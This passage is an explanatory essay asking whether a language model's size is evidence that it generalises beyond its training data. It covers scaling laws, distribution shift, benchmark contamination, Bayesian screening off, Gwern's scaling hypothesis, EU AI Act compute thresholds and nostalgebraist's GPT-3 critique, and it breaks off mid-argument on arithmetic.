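# Is scale alone evidence that a large language model will generalise beyond its training data?

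## What scale, generalisation and evidence mean

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers have spent years making the models larger, and the larger ones have been more capable across a wide range of work. Many people conclude that a model so large and so expensive to train must be able to handle problems unlike anything in its training data. Others would rather know how it compares with a much smaller system tuned for one job. A third group withholds judgement until the model has solved tasks that are new to it. These groups disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "scale", "generalisation" and "evidence".

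### Training a language model

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Even the smallest of the Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 600 million of them.

The first and longest stage is pretraining, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The developer starts with a model whose parameters are random. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each token based on the tokens before it. The developer's software then compares these predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make the real text more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. After enough repetitions, the result is a base model, which can continue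 a text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

After pretraining, developers post-train the base model on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what gives the model access to it. This division is rough, since post-training uses its own data, which also count as part of what the model has been trained on.

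"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the computation used in training. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that computation is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about as much computation as one with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, despite having ten times as many parameters. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) accepts the common belief that bigger models trained with more computation are better, but warns that scaling is less simple than people now assume.

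### Loss, and the laws that predict it

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. For a text of k tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the actual second token and so on, the loss is

L = −(1/k) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

Take the sentence "The cat sat down", treat each word as one token, and invent some probabilities.

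| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 2.77 |
| cat | 1/32 | 3.47 |
| sat | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| down | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 8.32, and the loss is a quarter of that, 2.08. Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, also give the formula for perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The perplexity here is 8, meaning that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "cat" a probability of 1/16 instead of 1/32, the loss would fall to 1.91.

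Every token has the same weight in this average, so the one symbol on which a proof depends counts no more than a comma. The average measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, as Raschka points out about the loss figures OpenAI published in late 2026.

Bigger models do tend to have lower loss, including on text that cannot have been in their training data. Greene ran three Qwen3 models on news articles from 2026, a year after their release. The smallest model needed 0.80 bits to encode each byte of text, a model of 4 billion parameters needed 0.66, and one of 14 billion needed 0.60. (The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03.)

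A scaling law turns this tendency into a formula. Lovelace and colleagues credit the version in widest use, the Chinchilla law, to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to many training runs that use little compute. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because part of language can't be predicted from what came before. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too little text. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists two published fits in which α is about 0.34. At that value, multiplying the parameters by ten reduces A/N^α to a little under half of its original size and leaves E unchanged.

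The law forecasts the loss of a large training run, on text of the same kind, before the run takes place. The forecast also depends on conditions that people tend to omit when they say that bigger is better. The Chinchilla law assumes that the model trains on each piece of text only once. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeated the text up to 16 times. With enough repetition the loss rose again, and it rose sooner in larger models. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which parameters grow without limit while text and training stay fixed. The Chinchilla formula still gives a finite loss close to what the data allow, although one should expect a model no better than an uninformed guess.

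Careful tuning also matters, especially for small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. They could see no law with 4 or 16 combinations, but got an accurate one with 256. A small model may therefore predict badly just because it was poorly tuned.

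The scaling law does not reliably predict performance on tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. We also cannot assume that loss on one kind of text predicts loss on another, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code.

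For purely mathematical reasons, a model can also reach low loss without behaving well on unfamiliar input. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small model on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it prompts that are impossible in that language, such as "abaa". In 43.7% of cases, its completions still followed the rule that the two letters appear equally often. They trained two more models with an extra signal that pushed one towards the rule on such prompts and the other away from it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the rule. Impossible prompts never appear in the test text, so a model's responses to them can't affect the average loss. Few strings are strictly impossible in real web text, but the paper proves a similar result for prompts that are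 merely very rare.

### Unfamiliar in what way?

In its weakest sense, generalisation means doing well on new cases from the same source as the training data. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount that for decades researchers mostly tested only for this, by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Models that reached human-level scores this way often failed once the data changed. The three camps disagree about generalisation in a stronger sense, which means doing well out of distribution, on cases that differ from the training data in some way one can state.

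A model's training data might contain school arithmetic problems about shopping, each two or three steps long, in which the word "altogether" nearly always indicates addition.

| What is new | Example of a test case |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same sums, written like a text message |
| Topic | The same sums, about rainfall |
| Length | Problems that take ten steps |
| Combination | A discount and a currency conversion in one problem, where the training data had them only separately |
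| A reversed correlation | Problems that contain "altogether" and need subtraction |
| Kind of task | Finding the mistake in somebody else's solution |

Statisticians classify differences between training data and new data by which probability distribution changes. If x is a problem and y is its right answer, p(x) describes which problems turn up, and p(y|x) describes which answer is right for a given problem. New wording, topics, lengths and combinations change p(x) but leave p(y|x) the same. This is called covariate shift.

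The reversed correlation is also a change in which problems appear, as long as the rules of arithmetic stay the same. It fits what *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift, where the same groups of cases appear in different proportions. For example, problems that use "altogether" but require subtraction might go from 2% of the problems to 90%. A model that had relied on the word as a sign of addition would then do worse than a coin toss, however good its earlier scores.

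A new kind of task can change p(y|x), because the same text now calls for a different answer. Hupkes and colleagues call this label shift, and others call it concept shift. In the extreme case, every yes becomes a no, and a model of any size would fail without some indication of the change. For language models, the prompt provides that indication by describing the task.

A model's success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence that it will succeed with another, so saying that a model "generalises" means very little without specifying to what. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared models of up to 30 billion parameters on several out-of-distribution test sets for a single task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found no consistent trend across the test sets.

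### The trouble with "outside the training data"

To show that a test case lies outside the training distribution, you have to know that distribution. This is easy for the imaginary shopping problems. But large models train on much of the public web, which also contains rainfall problems, ten-step problems and many examples of teachers correcting mistakes. Hupkes and colleagues found so many studies that simply assumed the training and test data differed that they gave the practice its own category, "assumed shift". The researchers in those studies often had no choice, because they had no access to the training data.

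Access to information about training data has not improved much. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. European Union law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 such summaries and 46 models that lacked one. It gave the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ for usefulness. Such summaries are of little help in checking for overlap because, according to the same group's report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers name Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without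 saying which version they used, and none lists the websites it crawled itself.

Even when developers publish all their training data, reworded copies of test items are hard to filter out. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the fully public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that match a test item in substance but not in wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Developers normally use filters that look for matching strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these reworded copies. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both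 halves. Accuracy did not rise on a related set of puzzles, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those from the start.

These figures depend on a broad definition of a copy. A training item counts if it poses a more general problem than the test item or supplies the key idea. Many MBPP exercises, such as flattening a nested list, are covered in any programming course, so we should expect to find them on the web. By this definition, a student who had read the textbook would also count as contaminated. A better search tool won't settle the dispute over where learning the method ends and having seen the question begins.

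Researchers can also try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text, for example by checking whether it predicts the text unusually well. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that such signals can be weak in modern models. A more reliable method is to use material that did not exist when training ended, as Greene did with the news of 2026. This rules out copying, but the text is still similar in kind to the training data, because this year's news reads a lot like last year's.

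### When a fact counts as evidence

A fact is evidence for a hypothesis if the fact is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, a teaching page, measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means the fact is no evidence either way. Bayes' theorem is central to the account of evidential support in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. It implies that your odds on the hypothesis after learning the fact should be your earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

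In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, someone tests 200 models, half large and half small, on truly unfamiliar tasks.

| Models | How many | How many pass |
|---|---|---|
| Large, low pretraining loss | 80 | 72 |
| Large, high pretraining loss | 20 | 2 |
| Small, low pretraining loss | 20 | 18 |
| Small, high pretraining loss | 80 | 8 |

Of the 200 models, 100 pass and 100 fail, so a model picked at random has a 50% chance of passing. Large models make up 74% of those that pass and 26% of those that fail, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Learning that the model is large therefore raises its chance of passing to 74%, so size is fairly good evidence that a model will pass.

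Suppose instead that you learn the model has low loss. Of the models that pass, 90% have low loss, compared with 10% of those that fail. The ratio is 9, so the chance of a pass becomes 90%. Also learning that the model is large doesn't change that chance, because 72 of the 80 large low-loss models pass and so do 18 of the 20 small ones, which is 90% in both cases.

Philosophers call this screening off. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, a draft epistemology paper, traces the idea to Hans Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time*. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a pavement that is more likely to be slippery at night because a sprinkler runs then. Someone who already knows whether the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from the time of day.

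Size can still have an effect when loss screens it off. In the invented example, size may well lower the loss, just as nightfall brings on the sprinkler. Screening off can also be partial. If 76 of the 80 large low-loss models had passed but only 14 of the 20 small low-loss models, the chances of passing would have been 95% and 70%, and knowing a model's size would still have helped predict whether it passed, even with its loss known.

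Whether a real model's size helps predict its capabilities once its loss is known is an empirical question. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or design, if they were pretrained on the same data. This condition matters because models from rival companies almost never share their data, and the string-completing models of Reizinger and colleagues, which had equal loss but behaved very differently, had received different training signals.

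The claim that scale alone is evidence of generalisation could answer any of three questions. The first is whether a model's size, if that is all you know about it, raises the odds that it will cope with unfamiliar tasks. The second is whether size still changes those odds once you also know the model's pretraining loss. The third is whether, once you have its results on some unfamiliar tasks, size further helps predict how it will do on those nobody has tried.

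## The view that size is a sign of general ability

The belief that a large model must be a general one comes mostly from a single experiment. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. This was more than ten times as many as any earlier language model had, not counting models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

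In 2020, developers usually pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples of one task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, objected that nobody can collect such a dataset for every task people want done. They also thought fine-tuning could harm generalisation, because a powerful model trained on a narrow set of examples can exploit accidental patterns in them. They cited evidence that larger fine-tuned models do not necessarily do better out of distribution. So the case for scale did not start from the assumption that a larger model handles novelty better however it is trained.

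They instead used few-shot prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged after pretraining and puts solved examples in the prompt. For each test item, they drew examples at random from the task's training set, typically 10 to 100, which was as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. The unsolved item came last, and the model continued the text. They also ran the tests with one example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

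In one of the tests, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer must be a single word, so the model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Adding solved fill-in-the-blank examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86% but lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

That smallest model had 125 million parameters, and the researchers trained six more between it and GPT-3. They averaged the results over 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot scores rose steadily with size, and few-shot scores rose faster. The widening gap suggests that larger models make better use of new information in the prompt, as well as storing more facts. If extra parameters only stored more facts, we would expect the two scores to rise at about the same rate. Brown and colleagues drew this conclusion cautiously, and warned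 that the average was not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

Examples in a prompt can teach a model a new task, but they can also just indicate which familiar task the user wants. On LAMBADA they seem mostly to have shown GPT-3 what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues left open, in a footnote, whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, a distinction that matters a great deal for judging generalisation.

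"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on some tasks that were unlikely to appear directly in its training text, such as unscrambling words, three-digit arithmetic and using an invented word after seeing it defined once. GPT-3 showed some skill at all of them. The paper also suggests that WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, may have been out of distribution for GPT-3, because its score there rose from 14% with no examples to 42% with many, while its score on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, rose only from 64% to 71%. But this suggestion is based on the same scores it is meant to explain, so it is a guess about the training distribution and not a test of generalisation.

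GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading comprehension tests. On some tasks it did worse than BERT, a far smaller fine-tuned model.

All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so parameters and computation rose together while the amount of text stayed fixed. The loss fell as they rose, close to the path that earlier scaling laws had predicted. This is good evidence that, among models trained alike, a bigger one is more likely to do well across a range of tasks. But the bigger models in this family almost always had lower loss, so we can't tell from them whether size is further evidence of general ability once we know the loss.

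### The scaling hypothesis

No one should extend a correlation to new cases without a mechanism to explain it. The best-known proposal is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern about the implications of GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as "the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data".

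Gwern begins with what goes wrong in small models, and sums up the problem as "neural nets are lazy". A network can lower its loss in many ways, and it finds the shallow ones first, such as memorising pieces of text or learning which words tend to appear together. If the text is scarce or monotonous, these shortcuts work well enough, and training ends before the network learns anything better.

The remedy is to train on so many examples that shortcuts take up more space in the network than a general method. A table with the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, and allowing one more digit raises that to a hundred million, while the school method of carrying stays the same length. Gwern grants that a network could probably store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space a general procedure would take up, so memorising is more compact when there is little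 text. The web contains far too much arithmetic for memorising to stay more compact. After enough examples and enough training, the most compact way to predict the sums is to add. A network that really adds should also be able to add numbers longer than any in its training data, which can be tested.

Web text also switches constantly between tasks, with small variations each time, so learning every variant separately is inefficient. It is more efficient to learn a general method of working out the task from the preceding text and continuing it. Such a method would explain few-shot prompting, since the same process that helps a model predict the rest of a web page also lets it pick up a task it was not trained to do. Gwern thinks that GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3, was too small to learn this method, or perhaps had too little training.

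In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from 2022, Gwern argues that generality needs so much size because of the order in which models learn. Knowing facts lowers the loss a great deal, while reasoning correctly or following an instruction only occasionally helps predict the next token. A model therefore memorises an enormous number of facts before reasoning and following instructions become worth learning.

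The original essay follows this order through training, measuring the model's progress in bits per character of English text. A model that has learned nothing uses 8 bits per character because it assigns equal probability to every possible byte.

| Bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
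| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for what people can achieve |

Reductions in loss look tiny late in training. If a model guesses at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she", its loss is less than 0.02 bits per character higher than that of a model that is always right. Failing to account for a character's death in a story raises the average loss by far less. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable, because they require the most reasoning.

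It does not follow that a model with very low loss must have made those particular reductions.

 

Greene's measurements are a reason not to infer general ability from good average prediction. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needed 0.60 bits per byte on the news of 2026. An English character nearly always takes up one byte, so this fairly small model's score is already below Gwern's figure for people, though the comparison is rough because the human estimate comes from different text. The low score doesn't show that the model understands everything a journalist does. Presumably it predicts names, stock phrases and quotations better than people do, which makes up for worse predictions where the next word depends on reasoning. Gwern avoids this problem by supposing a model that predicts as well as a person on every string, which is a much stronger condition than doing so on average.

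Gwern also had doubts. Before GPT-3, the argument felt "too much like a magic trick". Training might have required more text than exists, or networks might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. The results reasonably changed Gwern's mind, but this means that much of the support for the mechanism comes from the same correlation it explains.

This view also gives little guidance about which abilities a larger model will have. Measured in natural logarithms, loss fell by only about a quarter between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from 2.30 to 1.73. Gwern puts the fall at about half, but that comparison mixes base-2 and natural logarithms. By the same scaling formula, a thousand times more computation would reduce the loss to 1.24. In the essay's imaginary dialogue, Gwern is asked what abilities such a fall would bring and answers "I don't know". One reason, according to Du (2024), is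 that some abilities are absent from models with higher loss, so nobody can extrapolate them from those models' scores. When OpenAI published its own loss figures in late 2026, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A believer in scale can therefore expect a larger model to do new things, but can't say whether it can do any particular unfamiliar task.

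One of Gwern's forecasts from 2022 was directly about unfamiliar input. Gwern expected the largest image models to become robust to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a model. In a 2025 note, Gwern marks this forecast as "not yet proven" and adds that researchers dropped the subject, partly because they had turned to small models.

### Prediction as compression

Six years after GPT-3, OpenAI's chief scientist restated the case in terms of compression. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) grants that developers build modern AI systems with a variety of methods, but argues that these methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of text.

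Prediction and compression are so closely equivalent that the compressed length of a sentence can be calculated from the probabilities a model gives its words. In the earlier example, "The cat sat down", the model gave the four words probabilities of 1/16, 1/32, 1/4 and 1/2. A method called arithmetic coding divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first word, each as wide as that word's probability. "The" gets a slice 1/16 wide. That slice is divided in the same way for the second word, so "cat" gets 1/32 of it, and so on until the whole sentence corresponds to an interval 1/4096 wide. Since 4096 is 2¹², about 12 binary digits (bits) are enough to pick out a number inside the interval, and anyone with the same model can recover the sentence from that number. As ordinary text, the sentence's 16 characters take up 128 bits. The better model, which gave "cat" a probability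 of 1/16, needs about 11 bits.

Greene explains that the average number of bits per token is the pretraining loss in another unit, so a developer who lowers the loss is building a better compressor.

Compression is thought to lead to intelligence because a program that knows only which words go together wastes bits whenever the next word depends on physics or on somebody's motives. In one of Gwern's examples, a model expects ice cream put in a freezer to "melt". Each such mistake makes the compressed text longer, so training penalises all of them at once. Pachocki thinks reinforcement learning and the other later methods draw on what the model had to learn to avoid these mistakes. That is why Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, and why OpenAI released the loss of 13 of its models on held-out code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra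 and Denain, 2026) analyses those losses.

This argument favours low loss, and it supports size only to the extent that size lowers the loss. Taken strictly, it even counts against size, because the recipient of a compressed text needs the model to decode it, and GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. If two models have the same loss, the smaller one is the better compressor. The sender and recipient can avoid sending the parameters by training identical models as the text arrives. Compression then depends on how quickly the loss falls during training, and a high parameter count still doesn't improve it by itself.

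The argument also concerns a particular body of text. Suppose that one document in a thousand calls for an unusual kind of reasoning, and that a model wastes 50 bits on each of them. Averaged over all documents, the waste is a twentieth of a bit per document, which hardly anyone would notice. On a test containing only such documents, the average would be 50 bits.

### Two meanings of "hard to train"

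People often add that a model so difficult to train must have learned something deep. "Difficult" can refer to the prediction problem the model has to solve or to the money and engineering its developers put into training it, and these are very different kinds of evidence.

Gwern's argument depends on the prediction problem being difficult, because a network can get by on shortcuts when the text is easy. The text must also contain patterns that the network can find, and general rules must be a more efficient way of capturing them than memorising. A record of coin tosses is as hard to predict as anything could be, but a model learns nothing from it because it has no patterns to find.

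Variety seems to matter more than difficulty. Gwern mentions experiments with CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned them one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. For the same reason, Gwern expects the most useful problems to resemble each other without being too similar. A model can learn each very common problem separately, and it may see too few cases of a very rare one to do more than memorise them.

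However, the difficulty of the prediction problem is weak evidence about a particular model. The 125-million-parameter model in the GPT-3 experiment trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3 itself, but examples in the prompt improved its performance much less, so hard text helped only a model large enough to benefit from it. The difficulty of the problem is also of little use in choosing between today's large models, which all train on huge and varied collections of text that outsiders mostly can't inspect.

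The cost of a training run mainly reflects what its developers expected. Gwern puts the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million and describes the run as a bet by a company that believed the scaling hypothesis when its richer rivals did not. Google's laboratories had the hardware, money and people, but Gwern thinks they lacked conviction in the hypothesis.

A company's expectations about a model can be evidence of the model's ability if they have some basis. Suppose a company makes a forecast from small trial runs and pays for the full training run only if the forecast is favourable. The forecast is favourable for 80% of the runs that would produce a broadly capable model and for 40% of the others. An outsider who learns that the company paid should then double the odds that the model is broadly capable, but someone who has already seen the forecast learns nothing more from the payment.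 In practice the evidence is weaker, because such forecasts usually predict loss rather than broad ability, and because companies that believe in scaling will all spend heavily whether or not that belief is true.

Difficulty in engineering a training run is weaker evidence of general ability than the money spent on it. A run can be difficult because chips fail or somebody chose the settings badly, and neither makes the model more capable. People who believe in scale have especially little reason to cite this difficulty as evidence. Gwern, for example, was impressed by GPT-3 precisely because its design was old and plain and its training method "the dumbest way possible", and claims that larger networks are often more stable to train than small ones.

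The expense of training can also make the evidence less reliable. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining was too expensive. They instead estimated afterwards how much this had affected the results. They judged the effect minimal for most benchmarks, and for the few where it might have been larger, they marked the results with an asterisk or withheld them.

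### Size thresholds in European law

European Union law includes a rule that infers a model's generality from its size. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that supply "general-purpose AI models", so it has to distinguish these from specialised ones. According to the consultation text published by Open Future (2025), Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the distinction on a model's capabilities, in particular its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

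Recital 98 then offers a substitute for testing. As the European Commission quotes it in its guidance, models with "at least a billion of parameters" should count as displaying significant generality if they were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Self-supervision is training in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as in next-token prediction. The recital therefore considers the data and training method as well as the number of parameters.

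In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission switched from counting parameters to measuring training computation. Its indicative criterion is more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training and the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission regards generating language as a strong sign of general ability because of its role in reasoning and representing knowledge. Models limited to a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, fall outside the definition however much computation was used to train them.

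Article 51 of the Act, in the version adopted in 2024, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must do more to assess and reduce risks.

The GPT-3 family shows how differently these lines fall. The figures for computation use the approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Operations in training | Over a billion parameters? | Over 10²³ operations? | Over 10²⁵ operations? |
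|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | No | No | No |
| 1.3 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | Yes | No | No |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | Yes | No | No |
| 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | No |

A model can also pass 10²³ operations with well under a billion parameters. One with 600 million parameters would do so if its developer trained it on 28 trillion tokens.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their suppliers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Union amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament Research, 2025, *AI Act*, since updated).

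The case for such thresholds is practical. A developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of text before training starts, so everybody can know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. Counting operations is easy, and the count doesn't depend on how skilfully somebody prompts the model. Nor can a developer change it by training the model on test questions. A regulator who only needs to decide which models to examine more closely can tolerate some mistakes, provided that those models are then examined.

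Critics reply that the measure is vague and out of date. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that a model below the Commission's threshold may count as general-purpose and one above it may not, depending on whether it has "significant generality", a term the guidelines don't define. In 2022 Gwern predicted that parameter counts would stop growing in conventional designs, because the new scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues implied that the largest models had been trained on too little text for their size.

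A measure based on training computation reflects the amount of text used, but not improvements in how efficiently developers use that computation. The commentator Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers perplexity as a measure because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model equal to one that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take only 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and would fall outside the presumption in Article 51.

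The Commission can change the Act's threshold and can designate a model that falls below it, and the developer of a model above it can argue for an exception. But the recitals describe generality as the ability to perform a wide range of tasks. Those tasks might all be familiar from the training data, so a model could meet the definition and still fail on a new kind of problem.

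## The view that smaller tuned systems are the better yardstick

A test score means little until you know what a smaller tuned system would get on the same test. In late May 2020, right after OpenAI released its GPT-3 paper, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020) that a model with 175 billion parameters had done only fairly well on the standard benchmarks. The blogger was nonetheless an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and had built a Tumblr bot around it.

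GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that researchers had already enlarged several times, from 213 million parameters in the original version to 17 billion in early 2020. Brown and colleagues themselves noted that each enlargement had brought improvements. People who thought that large models acquire general methods and people who thought that they merely store more patterns could therefore both expect a still larger transformer to score higher, so higher scores alone don't favour either view. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 was the real advance, because when it appeared people didn't yet know how much a transformer would gain from being bigger.

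### GPT-3 against BERT

The clearest comparison with a small system is on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Brown and colleagues put 32 solved examples of each task in GPT-3's prompts, 256 in all. They compared the model with BERT-Large, which has 355 million parameters. GPT-3 has about 490 times as many and took about 590 times as much computation to pretrain, but BERT-Large was fine-tuned on SuperGLUE's 125,000 training examples.

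| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-3, prompted | BERT-Large, tuned | Best tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
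| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| Average of all eight tasks | | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 and BERT-Large had similar averages but differed widely on individual tasks. GPT-3 beat BERT-Large on four of the eight, by more than 20 points on COPA, but did no better than chance on WiC. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of WiC without success. They suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two pieces of text, possibly because it processes text only from left to right, while BERT uses the words on both sides of each word.

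Scores of this kind did not much interest nostalgebraist, who compared GPT-3 to a ten-year-old maths prodigy whose parents boast about a perfect score on a school test rather than a new theorem. GPT-2 had impressed nostalgebraist by being good at so many things that its score on any one benchmark seemed unimportant.

### What more examples added

If GPT-3 got its SuperGLUE scores by learning the tasks from the prompt, we would expect the scores to keep rising as the prompt included more examples. On the benchmark's development data, which researchers use for trial runs, GPT-3 averaged 58.2 with no examples, 68.9 with one example per task and 73.2 with 32. The first example added 10.7 points, and the other 31 together added 4.3. To nostalgebraist, this was "a pretty flat line" that showed little learning on the fly.

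Even the first jump is less impressive than it looks. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 0% on WiC, where guessing would get 50%, so presumably it wasn't answering in the required form. One example brought it up to about chance, which alone adds six points to the eight-task average, more than half of the jump, although GPT-3 still couldn't do the task.

The paper has better evidence of learning elsewhere. In one artificial task, GPT-3 had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Such strings are probably rare in real text, so Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 really was learning the task from the prompt. The blogger nostalgebraist missed the graph for this task on a first reading, and on a second found it more impressive than the SuperGLUE graph but of little significance for understanding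 language.

### The arithmetic dilemma

GPT-3's arithmetic excited many readers. Brown and colleagues found that it got 80% of three-digit additions right when the prompt contained 50 solved examples of such sums, compared with 66% with one example and 34% with none. It can't have memorised many of the answers, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems. It also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which one would expect from a system that calculates.

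Assuming GPT-3 was really calculating, nostalgebraist saw two ways it might do this. One is that it had learned ordinary addition from the many sums in its training text. A few examples should then be enough, because they only need to show that the task is addition. A rival rule that agreed with addition on half of all sums would fit ten random examples only about once in a thousand times. The fiftieth example could rule out only very strange alternatives, such as a system identical to addition except that "52" means 37.

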